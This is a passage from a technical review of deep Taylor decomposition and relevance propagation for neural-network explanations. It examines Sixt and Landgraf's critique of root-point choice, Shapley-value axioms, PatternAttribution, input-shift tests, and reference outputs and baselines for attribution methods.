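### The origin as a root

The same problem underlies the objection to using the origin as a root when biases are negative. In Sixt and Landgraf's counterexample, every bias is −1, so the gradient at the origin is zero. The origin therefore lies in a different linear region from any input with a positive output.

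The neuron max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) outputs 2 at the input (2, 1). An ordinary Taylor expansion at the origin assigns no relevance to x_1 or x_2 and leaves the full 2 in the remainder. The z-rule avoids this problem because it expands at the hinge, at the point where the line from the input to the origin crosses it.

The objection does affect LRP-0 when someone presents it as an expansion at the origin. For this neuron, LRP-0 assigns 2 and 1 to the inputs and −1 to the bias. These numbers come from extending the neuron's active piece to the origin, where the extended piece equals −1 but the neuron itself outputs zero. LRP-0 is therefore an exact expansion of the active piece, but the origin is not a root of that piece.

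### Where the roots fell in an experiment

Sixt and Landgraf explicitly computed the rules' roots for a small network to find out whether the roots stay in the permitted region. The network was untrained and had 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLU neurons, with random weights and non-positive biases. Their relevance scores differed from those of Captum, an open-source explanation library, by less than 10⁻⁸.

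They then drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1, and compared the network's gradient at each input with its gradient at the root points. Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, but separate regions can also have equal gradients, so the test can pass a root that is in the wrong region.

Every rule would have scored 100% if all the roots had been in the right region, but LRP-0, the gamma rule, the w-squared rule and the z-plus rule all scored less. The gamma rule, with its parameter set to 1, lowers exciting inputs twice as fast as inhibiting ones, and only 38.70% of its roots passed the test.

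Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether moving to the root changed the network's output. For the gamma rule, the output was exactly the same at 13.85% of the roots. They concluded that at least these roots do not explain the output.

Such roots can occur even when a neuron's expansion is exact. Consider

f = max(0, x_1 − x_2) + max(0, 2x_2)

At (2, 1), the two neurons output 1 and 2, so f = 3. The w-squared rule's root for the neuron max(0, x_1 − x_2) is (1.5, 1.5). That neuron outputs zero there, but the other outputs 3, so f is still 3. The root is therefore a suitable reference for explaining why the first neuron outputs 1 instead of 0, but a poor one for explaining why the network outputs 3 instead of 0, which is what most people want a heatmap to explain.

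The published pseudocode computes roots differently from the theory, and this affects which points the experiment tested. In the theory and the paper's own formula, a root lowers the neuron's pre-activation to zero. The pseudocode lowers it by the amount of the neuron's relevance, which gives the same root for the output neuron but generally not for hidden neurons. For example, if a neuron has inputs (2, 1), weights of 1, no bias and a relevance of 2, the theory's z-plus root is (0, 0). The pseudocode stops at (0.667, 0.333), where the neuron still outputs 1. Stopping early probably makes a root more likely to pass the gradient test. When the relevance is larger than the pre-activation, the pseudocode lowers the pre-activation below zero, which probably makes a root less likely to pass.

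Sixt and Landgraf argue that an untrained network is enough for their purpose because they only need one counterexample to disprove a claim. This is reasonable if the claim is that the rules always choose roots within the network's linear region. But the 38.70% figure is not an estimate for trained image classifiers, whose weights and inputs are far from random. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because such networks can have many more linear regions. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

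The percentages also do not measure how much a heatmap would change. A root counts as a failure whether its gradient differs slightly from the input's or points in the opposite direction. The experiment had no correct heatmap to compare with, so it could not show whether misplaced roots cause relevance to be assigned incorrectly.

### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

If ReLU's hinges are the problem, one could replace it with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version that has no region boundaries to cross between inputs. Sixt and Landgraf considered this and found two difficulties.

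A first-order expansion of a curved function is not exact, so good accuracy may require many higher-order terms. Softplus also has no exact root, because it never reaches zero. At z = 2, its value is 2.13. An expansion at z = 0 distributes 1.00 of this, leaves 0.69 undistributed because that is the value of softplus at z = 0, and omits the remaining 0.43. An expansion at z = −5 leaves less than 0.01 undistributed but omits 2.07, almost the entire output. Adding higher-order terms at −5 would not help, because the Taylor series around that point does not converge at z = 2.

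The other difficulty arises when one repeats the expansion through several layers. Suppose g(a) is the relevance of a neuron as a function of a single value a in the layer below, and r(a) is the root for that value. The relevance passed down is

R(a) = g′(r(a)) · (a − r(a))

Expanding R in the next layer down requires its derivative:

R′(a) = g′(r(a)) · (1 − r′(a)) + g″(r(a)) · r′(a) · (a − r(a))

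The last term contains a second derivative because the root moves when a changes. In a ReLU network, g″ is zero within a linear region, so the term vanishes. With softplus, it generally remains, so the next expansion brings in a third derivative, and so on. By Proposition 4, a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. They add that the same terms appear in transformers, the networks behind most language models, and in LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences.

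### Which function is being expanded?

Montavon and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the objection. Sixt (2024) repeats the paper's main conclusions in a doctoral thesis. *AttnLRP* (2024) still uses the deep Taylor framework to derive new rules for the attention layers of transformers.

However, the original derivation suggests that a root can be valid even if it lies outside the network's linear region, because each of the small expansions that Montavon and colleagues use only has to be exact for the function it expands.

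This is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer, which involves no approximation. The earlier function f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) is an example. At x = 3, the neuron max(0, x − 1) has its root at 1. The network's gradient is 2 at the input and 1 just above this root, so the root would fail the gradient test. But the neuron is linear from 1 to 3, so its expansion is exact.

Proposition 1 does not conflict with this example if read as a statement about a whole layer. If all the neurons in a layer share one root, their relevances must all be linear between that root and the input, and so must the network's output, which is their sum. Sixt and Landgraf use a single root per layer in their pseudocode for the full recursive method, whereas the standard propagation rules give each neuron its own root, which only has to satisfy the condition for that neuron. Elsewhere, Sixt and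 Landgraf state the condition neuron by neuron, but their gradient test uses the stricter condition on the whole network.

In deeper networks, whether the chosen root points are valid depends on the relevance model. In the network that opened this discussion, with a = max(0, x) and f = max(0, a − 1), the z-plus rule treats the hidden neuron's relevance as 2/3 of its output. This gives the correct value of 2 at x = 3, but the model differs from the actual relevance between x = 0 and x = 3.

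| x | Actual relevance of the hidden neuron | Relevance model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

The relevance model is a straight line from 0 to 3, so its Taylor expansion at x = 0 is exact. Expanding the actual relevance at the same point assigns no relevance to the input. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because they expand different functions.

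Sixt and Landgraf proved Proposition 1 for the full recursive method, which expands the actual relevance and recomputes it in the upper layers at every root. The training-free method computes the upper layers' relevance once, at the actual input, which Sixt and Landgraf describe as a simplification in their own implementation. Their experiment therefore tests the training-free method's roots against a requirement they proved for the full recursive method.

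However, the reply saves the individual expansions by giving up the claim that they expand the network's actual relevance. The model's constant factor is the neuron's relevance divided by its output, so the model always has the right value at the input, but its slopes may still be wrong. In the table, the model's slope is 2/3, while the actual slope at x = 3 is 1. This error has no effect when there is only one input, since that input receives all the relevance, but when there are several, the slopes help determine how much each one gets.

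A valid root can also lead to a bad heatmap, as in the earlier network with cancelling neurons, f = max(0, a_1 − a_2). At (2, 1), the z-plus root for a_1 is the origin, which lies at the edge of the correct linear region. Even so, a third of the relevance goes to an input that has no effect on the output.

A root can therefore fail a check of the network's linear regions even though its expansion is exact, or pass and still lead to a misleading result. A more direct test would compare the slopes of each neuron's actual relevance with those of its relevance model, using trained networks and real inputs. The defence assumes that the factor c_j is constant, and this test would measure how far it is from constant.

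## Does the theory single out one rule?

Deep Taylor decomposition turns the choice of a propagation rule into the choice of a root point. This helps only if the theory also limits which root points are allowed. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the limits are so weak that the theory could justify any explanation. Simple algebra shows that this is nearly true for a single neuron.

### The permissible splits for one neuron

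By the general propagation formula, any shares s_i that add up to 1 come from some root if a neuron's inputs can be any real numbers and none of its weights is zero. In a one-layer network, one could therefore split every neuron's relevance evenly among the pixels, which produces the uniform grey rectangle, or give all of it to the first pixel, which produces the dot in the corner. Montavon and colleagues used these two heatmaps to show that consistency was too weak a standard, but the Taylor expansion doesn't rule them out either when inputs are unrestricted.

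Limits on the inputs narrow the choice. The calculation below does not come from any of the papers, but it needs only the general propagation formula. If an input receives a share s_i of the neuron's relevance R, its root coordinate is

x̃_i = x_i − s_i R / w_i

Suppose that no share may be negative, and that the inputs come from other ReLU neurons, so no root coordinate may be negative either. For an exciting input, whose weight is positive, the root coordinate lies below the actual value and reaches zero when

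s_i = x_i w_i / R

An exciting input can't receive more relevance than this. For an inhibiting input, the root coordinate lies above the actual value, where the domain has no upper limit, so the input can receive all of the relevance.

The example neuron has inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, −1, 0.5), bias −0.5 and relevance 1. The formula caps the first input's share of the relevance at 2, which has no effect because no share can exceed 1. It caps the third input's share at 0.5 and sets no cap for the second input, which inhibits the neuron. These limits exclude only the splits that give the third input more than half of the relevance. If one plots every split into three non-negative shares as a point in a triangle, the excluded splits cover a quarter of its area.

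Pixel values have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the inhibiting inputs are capped too. Each input's cap is then q_i / R, where q_i is the numerator of the bounded-input rule. In the digit experiments, where pixel values run from −0.5 to 1.5, one pixel can account for at most 2|w_i| of a neuron's relevance. This rules out the dot in the corner if any neuron has more relevance than that to distribute. The bounded-input rule gives every input the same fraction of its cap, and the z-plus rule does the same for the exciting inputs only. Both rules therefore reflect the input domain, but the domain permits many other splits.

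The earlier split for the example neuron, which assigns all the relevance to the inhibiting input, is still allowed when inputs must be non-negative, because its root is at (2, 2, 1). The split reflects a real property of the neuron, since raising the second input to 2 would reduce the neuron's output to zero.

But it is a poor explanation of why the neuron fired. It is like saying that a car is moving because the driver isn't braking harder. The second input lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 1, and if the other two inputs were zero, no permitted value of the second could make the neuron fire. The same kind of explanation works for every active neuron that has an inhibiting input, whatever the neuron detects. In a one-layer network where each active neuron has an inhibiting input, a heatmap could consist entirely of inhibiting inputs and still be consistent.

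### Conditions that would leave one rule

One further condition singles out the z-plus rule. Inhibiting inputs must receive nothing, and the shares of the exciting inputs must depend only on those inputs and their weights. The shares must then remain permissible without the inhibition and the bias. In that case, R is the sum of the products x_i w_i, so the caps x_i w_i / R add up to exactly 1. Every exciting input must therefore receive its full cap, which gives the z-plus rule. The same reasoning fixed the first step of the original derivation, where zero was the only permissible root for a sum of non-negative outputs.

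This argument supports the z-plus rule better than choosing a convenient segment does. But it depends mainly on the condition, which assumes that inhibition should not affect how a neuron divides its relevance. Someone who objects to the z-plus rule for ignoring inhibition would reject the condition for the same reason.

Requiring the nearest permissible root would also leave a single answer, because the permissible points on a hinge form a convex set, which has only one point nearest to the input. However, which point is nearest depends on the units of measurement. If the example neuron's third input is recorded in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 10 and its weight 0.05. The neuron computes the same function, but the third input's share under the w-squared rule falls from 0.111 to about 0.001. The z-plus rule is unaffected because the product x_i w_i stays the same. The problem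 is less pressing for images, whose pixels all share one scale, than for data that mix quantities such as temperature and pressure.

### Fixed roots and gradient times input

In a network with several layers, the choice of roots matters in another way. Proposition 2 by Sixt and Landgraf applies to the full recursive method and concerns roots that are locally constant, meaning that they stay where they are when the input changes slightly. The recursion then yields

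R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

plus any relevance still present at the root, which is zero if x̃ is a true root.

The derivation for two layers is short. Write the output as f(x) = g(a), where a contains the outputs a_j of the hidden neurons, and let g_j be the slope of g with respect to a_j. This slope is constant within a linear region. Expanding g at a hidden root ã gives each hidden neuron the relevance

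R_j = g_j · (a_j − ã_j)

If ã_j is constant, R_j changes only when a_j does. Its slope with respect to input i is therefore g_j · ∂a_j/∂x_i. Expanding all these relevances at one input root x̃ and adding them up gives

R_i = Σ_j g_j · (∂a_j/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

By the chain rule, the sum of the products g_j · ∂a_j/∂x_i is the network's own gradient, which is the formula in the proposition.

The result no longer depends on the hidden root. In the earlier network with cancelling neurons, f = max(0, a_1 − a_2) with a_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2) and a_2 = max(0, x_2), the input (2, 1) gives hidden outputs of 3 and 1. A fixed hidden root at (1, 1) gives the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and 0, while one at (3, 3) gives them 0 and 2. With the input root (0, 1), both choices give the inputs scores of 2 and 0.

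With fixed roots, the recursion gives the same formula as a single expansion of the whole network, the method it was meant to replace. It also has the gradient's sudden jumps between linear regions. Sixt and Landgraf point out that fixed roots would be a natural choice, because the search would be needed only once per region. But the w-squared and z-plus roots generally move with the input, so the proposition does not reduce those rules to the gradient.

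The proposition generalises an older result about LRP-0, whose reference point is always the origin. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. They followed the relevance that passes from an output neuron k through the neurons j to an input i:

R_ik = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / x_j) · (x_j w_jk / x_k) · R_k

The hidden value x_j appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. If the output neuron starts with relevance R_k = x_k, x_k cancels too. This leaves x_i times the sum of w_ij w_jk over the active hidden neurons, and this sum is the derivative of the output with respect to x_i. The hidden values in any further layers cancel in the same way.

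The result depends on several conditions:

- The denominators include the bias, so that each one equals the output of an active neuron.
- The stabiliser ε is small enough to ignore.
- The starting relevance equals the output. If the network ends in a sigmoid function, which squeezes values into the range from 0 to 1, one has to start from the value before the sigmoid.
- The hidden neurons use a suitable nonlinearity, such as ReLU.

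The first condition separates LRP-0 from the z-rule, which leaves out the bias and so generally gives different scores from gradient times input. Kindermans and colleagues proved the equivalence separately by treating each bias as an input from a neuron that always outputs 1. Their proof also covers max-pooling.

On the last condition, Shrikumar and colleagues required only that the nonlinearities be piecewise linear, which is not quite strict enough. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed more generally that the epsilon rule with a negligible ε always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each neuron's output to its pre-activation replaces the slope of its nonlinearity. The ratio and the slope are both 1 for an active ReLU neuron and both 0 for an inactive one.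 But a ReLU neuron with its output capped at 1 is also piecewise linear, and at a pre-activation of 2 its ratio is 0.5 while its slope is 0.

For a sigmoid neuron, the slope and the ratio of output to pre-activation can differ greatly. At a pre-activation of 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoid or softplus neurons, and they suggested that such extreme ratios were the cause.

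### Roots that move with the input

If the hidden root changes with the input, the relevance of a hidden neuron becomes

R_j = g_j · (a_j − ã_j(a))

and its slope with respect to another hidden value a_k now includes the extra term −g_j · ∂ã_j/∂a_k. The scores in the next layer down therefore depend both on where the root is and on how it moves. This is the content of Proposition 3. Since the theory places no limit on the root's derivative, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "any explanation could be justified". They infer this from the form of the equation and do not construct roots that produce a chosen heatmap.

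Such roots are easy to construct for the network with cancelling neurons. For positive inputs, its output is f = x_1, so the second input has no effect. The hidden roots are the points (r, r), which give the two hidden neurons relevances of a_1 − r and r − a_2. The z-plus root has r = a_2, and expanding the exact relevances correctly assigns all the relevance to the first input, as before.

Now let r be the larger of x_1 and x_2, which one can also write in terms of the hidden values, as the larger of a_1 − a_2 and a_2. At the input (2, 1), this puts the hidden root at (2, 2), and each hidden neuron has a relevance of 1. For nearby inputs, the two relevances are

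R_1 = x_2 and R_2 = x_1 − x_2

The first has a root at (2, 0) and depends only on the second input, which therefore receives all of its relevance. The second is zero at (2, 2), and choosing that root also gives all of its relevance to the second input. The final scores are 0 and 2, so all the relevance goes to the input that has no effect.

This example breaks none of the theory's rules. The roots have no negative coordinates, each expansion is exact, and the relevances are never negative and add up to the output. The input roots also lie within or on the edge of the network's linear region, as Sixt and Landgraf require. Setting r between this value and the z-plus value can produce every split in between, so Sixt and Landgraf's claim holds as stated for non-negative scores on this network.

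It does depend on giving each hidden neuron its own input root. Suppose instead that all the hidden neurons share one. Because the hidden root always lies where g is zero, the hidden relevances add up to f however that root moves. Their slopes then add up to the slope of f, and the scores are again

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

The root's derivative has no effect, and an input with a gradient of zero receives no relevance. In the example, a shared root of the network must have x_1 = 0, so the only possible scores are 2 and 0.

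Sixt and Landgraf use a looser definition, which requires a root to lie in the correct linear region but not to have zero relevance. Under this definition, a moving root can change the scores even if the neurons share it, but the scores may no longer add up to the output. Nobody would choose the roots in the example for a real heatmap, but the theory gives no reason to reject them.

The training-free method, which people use in practice, avoids this problem. It replaces each neuron's relevance with a constant multiple of its output, so the calculation doesn't involve the derivative of a root. It still allows a choice of shares for each neuron, subject to the caps above and the requirement that every hidden layer preserve the product form x_i c_i.

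### Would axioms settle the choice?

Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When researchers apply them to a model, the players are the inputs, and a value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. An input's Shapley value is the average change in v when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time.

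*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists the four axioms that this method alone satisfies:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value with all players minus the value with none.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players receive the same score.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each game.
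- Null player: a player who never changes the value receives zero.

Breaking a game into simpler ones shows why only one method is left. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes how any game splits into dividends, the amounts that each group of players produces beyond what its smaller subgroups produce. Within a single dividend, the group's members are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom force an equal split among the members. Linearity then requires adding up these splits.

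No comparable theorem exists for deep Taylor decomposition, as Sixt and Landgraf observe. But the Shapley theorem starts from a value function, and someone has to decide what the model receives in place of an absent input. A common choice is to substitute the input's value at some baseline point. For the example neuron, three baselines give three different sets of scores:

| Baseline | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
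|---|---|---|---|
| Origin, (0, 0, 0) | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| z-plus root, (1.2, 1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Root at (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows match the deep Taylor shares for those roots, and the same holds for every root with non-negative shares. Starting from such a root, restoring each input to its actual value adds that input's share to the pre-activation. The total never falls below zero, so the ReLU never changes it, and the order in which the inputs are restored makes no difference. Every permissible split of a neuron's relevance therefore satisfies Shapley's axioms for some baseline, including the split that gives everything to the inhibiting input, and the baseline is as free a choice as the root was.

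Il Idrissi and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The axioms govern only how to combine the values of the different groups, so they cannot correct a badly chosen value function. The uniqueness theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, likewise applies only after choosing how the model represents absent inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list two common options. One replaces absent inputs with reference values, and the other averages over their likely values given the present inputs. The two value functions agree only if the inputs are statistically independent.

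With the second option, even an input that the model does not use can receive credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two variables and does not use a third, which is correlated with the first. When they use Shapley values to divide the variance of the model's output, the third variable receives a share of ρ²/4, where ρ is the correlation, or 16% when ρ is 0.8. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because knowing the third variable helps to predict the first and so changes the value function.

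Researchers also disagree about the axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the essential one, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained, and they doubt that the others matter much for explaining models. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports the criticism that efficiency, by forcing scores to add up, may distort them when variables are correlated or interact.

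Adding stronger requirements does not necessarily help. Ancona and colleagues considered requiring the scores of any group of inputs to add up to the change in output from removing that group. Because a group can be a single input, this would determine every score. But they proved that the methods they studied can meet the requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot capture how inputs interact.

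The condition that leaves only the z-plus rule could serve as an axiom of deep Taylor decomposition, but it would need support from outside the theory. Positivity would also need outside support, and there is evidence against it. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative scores from an image of a digit, the network's output rose, so those pixels had been counting against the classification. They left deep Taylor decomposition out of their comparison because it assumes that no pixels count against the classification.

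## Can the root point be chosen on better grounds?

Training data could supply the missing constraint. A neuron's weights and a single input don't determine its root point, but the way its inputs vary across many examples might. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2018) built a method called PatternAttribution on this idea in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. Four of them had earlier interpreted the z-rule and the w-squared rule as assumptions about the data.

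Their example is a neuron with two inputs and no bias:

x_1 = y + e, x_2 = e, with weights 1 and −1

Here y is the signal, which the neuron detects, and e is the distractor, which cancels when the neuron subtracts the second input from the first.

As in the earlier case of shared background noise, the w-squared rule gives each input half of the relevance. If y = 1 and e = 2, the inputs are (3, 2), and the z-rule assigns them 3 and −2, which depend mostly on the distractor. PatternAttribution learns the direction (1, 0) from the data and assigns all the relevance to the first input. Its root is (2, 2), the input with the signal removed and the distractor kept. Likewise, the ideal root for the building detector is a photograph with only the building blurred out.

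The z-plus rule also assigns all the relevance to the first input here, but only because that input has the positive weight. Suppose the data instead had the form x_1 = e and x_2 = e − y. The same weights recover y, and with y = 1 and e = 3 the input is again (3, 2). The second input carries the signal in this case, so the learned direction is (0, −1), the root is (3, 3), and the second input receives all the relevance. The weights, input and output are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only these can get both right. *Learning how to explain neural networks* accordingly treats the problem as ill-posed without data.

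### Estimating the signal

The simplest version of PatternAttribution assumes that the signal is a fixed direction a multiplied by the neuron's weighted sum y. The distractor is whatever remains, x − a y. Requiring the distractor to be uncorrelated with y gives

a_i = cov[x_i, y] / var[y]

Because y is the weighted sum of the inputs, the products w_i a_i add up to 1. Using a as the search direction in the general propagation formula therefore gives

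R_ij = a_i w_ij R_j

A ReLU neuron's inputs may vary differently when it is active and when it is not. The two-component version therefore estimates one direction for each state. Only the active one matters for relevance:

a_i = (E₊[x_i y] − E₊[x_i] E[y]) / Σ_i' w_i' (E₊[x_i' y] − E₊[x_i'] E[y])

Here E is an average over all examples and E₊ is an average over those in which y is positive.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues tested these estimators on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. A good estimator should leave little to predict. The estimator behind the w-squared rule helped somewhat in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher ones. Both learned estimators removed much more of the correlation between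 the remainder and the output.

This test favours the learned estimators, because they were fitted to remove this kind of correlation. A second, more independent test divided each of 50,000 validation images into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with their mean colour, starting with the most relevant. The two-component version made the network's confidence fall fastest, by a wide margin. But the linear version, which had done well on the first test, did worse than both the z-rule and the w-squared rule. A good estimate of each neuron's signal therefore does not guarantee a good heatmap for the whole network.

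PatternAttribution fixes each neuron's root for a given dataset, but the root then depends on the choice of dataset and on the definition of signal, which counts anything that varies with the neuron's output. If the distractor in the example rises by 0.5 on average whenever y rises by 1, the learned direction becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the shares become 1.5 and −0.5. The second input now receives negative relevance, although the neuron itself has not changed. Such correlations are common in photographs, where, for example, camels tend to stand on sand. The method also does not guarantee two of the original theory's requirements, since its shares can be negative and its roots can lie outside the input domain.

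### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test that some reference points fail. They add a constant m_i to every value of input i and correct each first-layer bias to

b_j − Σ_i m_i w_ij

The correction cancels the shift, so all the neurons' outputs and the network's gradient stay the same. They argue that a reliable heatmap should stay the same too.

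The z-rule, for example, fails on the two-input neuron. Adding 10 to both inputs changes them from (3, 2) to (13, 12), and the bias needs no correction because the weights sum to zero. The neuron still outputs 1, but the z-rule's scores change from 3 and −2 to 13 and −12.

The experiment used a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network had the same weights but took pixel values from −1 to 0, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. Other tests used shifts that varied from pixel to pixel, in the shape of a checkerboard and a hand-drawn cat.

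The comparison included integrated gradients, which multiplies each input's difference from a chosen baseline by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

| Method and reference point | Uniform shift | Checkerboard and cat shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
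| Integrated gradients, black image | Same heatmap | Heatmap changes |
| Deep Taylor, zero | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
| Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution root | Same heatmap | Same heatmap |

Every pixel in the black image has the lowest value in the dataset. A uniform shift changes that value by the same amount as the digit's pixels, so the difference between the digit and the baseline stays the same. A checkerboard shift changes some pixels more than others, so a uniform baseline cannot match it.

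For the cat, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues calculated the shift that would make gradient times input produce a cat-shaped heatmap, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Every method in the table except PatternAttribution then showed a cat in its explanation of a digit.

These results undermine the idea that zero is a neutral pixel value. Zero is black when values run from 0 to 1 and white when they run from −1 to 0, so one heatmap shows the digit relative to a black image and the other relative to a white one. Either comparison could be useful, but changing how the software stores images should not silently switch between them. Zero has a more consistent meaning inside the network, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero is inactive however the pixels are encoded.

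Deep Taylor decomposition fails this test when it uses the z-rule, whose reference is zero, but not when it uses the rules that Montavon and colleagues recommended for pixels. The w-squared rule divides relevance without using the input values. The bounded-input rule uses only a pixel's distances from its limits, which stay the same if the limits shift with the pixel. However, a shift can turn a negative bias positive, which changes the scores in any version that lets positive biases absorb relevance.

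PatternAttribution passes because adding a constant to an input does not change its covariance with the output. This argument holds exactly for the linear version, but in the two-component formula, a shift of m_i adds m_i (E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator, so re-estimating the learned direction from the shifted data generally changes it. Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] would remove the dependence on m_i.

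The test is also easy to pass. A rule that splits every neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs passes for any shift, and so does a heatmap that shows only the gradient.

### Choosing a reference output

Another approach is to make the reference part of the question. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, apply this to networks that predict a quantity, such as a price or an age. Three of the six, Samek, Müller and Montavon, had helped develop deep Taylor decomposition. They ask the user for a reference output ỹ and explain

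g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

A root of g is an input for which the network predicts ỹ. The scores, also in dollars, then explain why the prediction is, say, 1,200 dollars instead of the usual 1,000.

Their example is an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, so the item sells for 1,100. With a reference of zero, each bidder gets roughly half the credit. But if the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, the explanation needs to account for the extra 100, and only the first bidder was willing to pay more than 1,000.

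A reference output determines the scores here because only the larger bid affects the price. Every root at which the first bid is still larger gives scores of 100 and 0. In general, a reference output still allows many roots that give different scores. For example, if a price is the sum of two parts worth 700 and 500, and the reference is 1,000, the root (500, 500) assigns all of the extra 200 to the first part, while the root (700, 300) assigns it all to the second.

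Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest averaging the explanations over several roots, which reduces the bias from any single choice but requires more computation. If ỹ lies between zero and the prediction, one can also replace g with max(0, g) so that a root of the original function remains valid.

For relevance propagation, subtracting the reference output ỹ from the output changes only the final bias and leaves the explanation essentially the same. The method therefore rewrites the last layers around reference values for the hidden neurons. Many sets of hidden values produce ỹ, and a procedure called flooding selects one by lowering all the hidden values by the same amount, stopping each at zero, until the output equals ỹ. The reference values absorb most of the large hidden values, which represent coarse effects, so the explanation can focus on finer ones.

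In the auction example, the network computes the larger bid as half the sum of three hidden neurons, which output 2,000 for the total of the bids, 200 for the first bid's lead and 0 for the second's. Flooding lowers these outputs to 1,900, 100 and 0, so the first two neurons each contribute 50 to the extra 100. The z-plus rule then gives the bidders 77.5 and 22.5. Scaling down the scores for a zero reference would give them 59 and 41, so flooding gets closer to the intended 100 and 0 but does not reach it.

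Letzgus and colleagues found a similar improvement on five small datasets, using Shapley values as the standard. The rewritten networks had an average squared error more than 22% lower than scaling did. Retraining the network to predict g reduced the error by 17%. However, the standard also depends on a choice, because they calculated the Shapley values with max(0, g).

Retraining can also change the model's predictions, and therefore what the heatmaps explain. In a test on molecules, retraining a model with a reference based on the average energy per atom made its heatmaps show the chemical bonds more clearly. But when one bond in a molecule was stretched, the original model predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained model predicted 2.46.

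An age-prediction example shows the benefit of a reference output. For a photograph of a 96-year-old, the heatmap highlighted all the facial features when the reference was 10 years, but mainly the area around the eyes when it was 80. The two heatmaps explain the prediction relative to different ages, and the user can choose which comparison matters. Setting the reference output makes part of the choice of root point explicit, but the flooding procedure still determines the rest.

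Sometimes the function has only one root. Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, explain networks that try to reproduce their input, where a large error can reveal an anomaly. The error is zero only if the reproduction equals the input, so the input is the only possible root. For the mean squared error, the slope at that root is zero, so the scores come from the second-order term and equal each feature's share of the error. This determines the root only for the first step of the backward pass. The remaining layers still need the usual rules and choice of roots.

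### Contrasting cases and other baselines

A reference can also come from real examples of another class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a network that detects tumours in microscope slides. For a slide with a tumour, the method takes its reference from patches of slides without one. The paper argues that a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the network, and that the average of the dataset tends to resemble the more common class. A tumour-free reference has a clear medical meaning, but someone still has to select the patches, and a network with many classes has many possible contrasts.

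The choice can matter a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
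| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral version, which goes from the baseline to the image along a different path, depends least on the baseline. But each method has a different best baseline, so this kind of test does not identify a baseline that is best in general.

Another option is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including expected gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the training data. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but someone has to choose the distribution of baselines.

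Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the search for a baseline with an output near zero, pointing out that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black image. They let the user choose any reasonable input as the baseline, and the scores explain the difference between its output and that of the original input, so no root is needed. Their default baseline is an image of zeros because, they argue, people and networks both perceive pixel values relative to zero. The constant-shift test is evidence against that default, since what zero looks like depends on the encoding.

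Deep Taylor decomposition cannot adopt such a baseline directly. Cui and Fan find the baseline for a hidden layer by running the baseline image through the network. They criticise a method that sets the hidden baseline to zero because no identifiable image corresponds to it. The same criticism applies to deep Taylor roots, because each hidden neuron has its own root in the layer below and nothing ensures that any image would produce those values.

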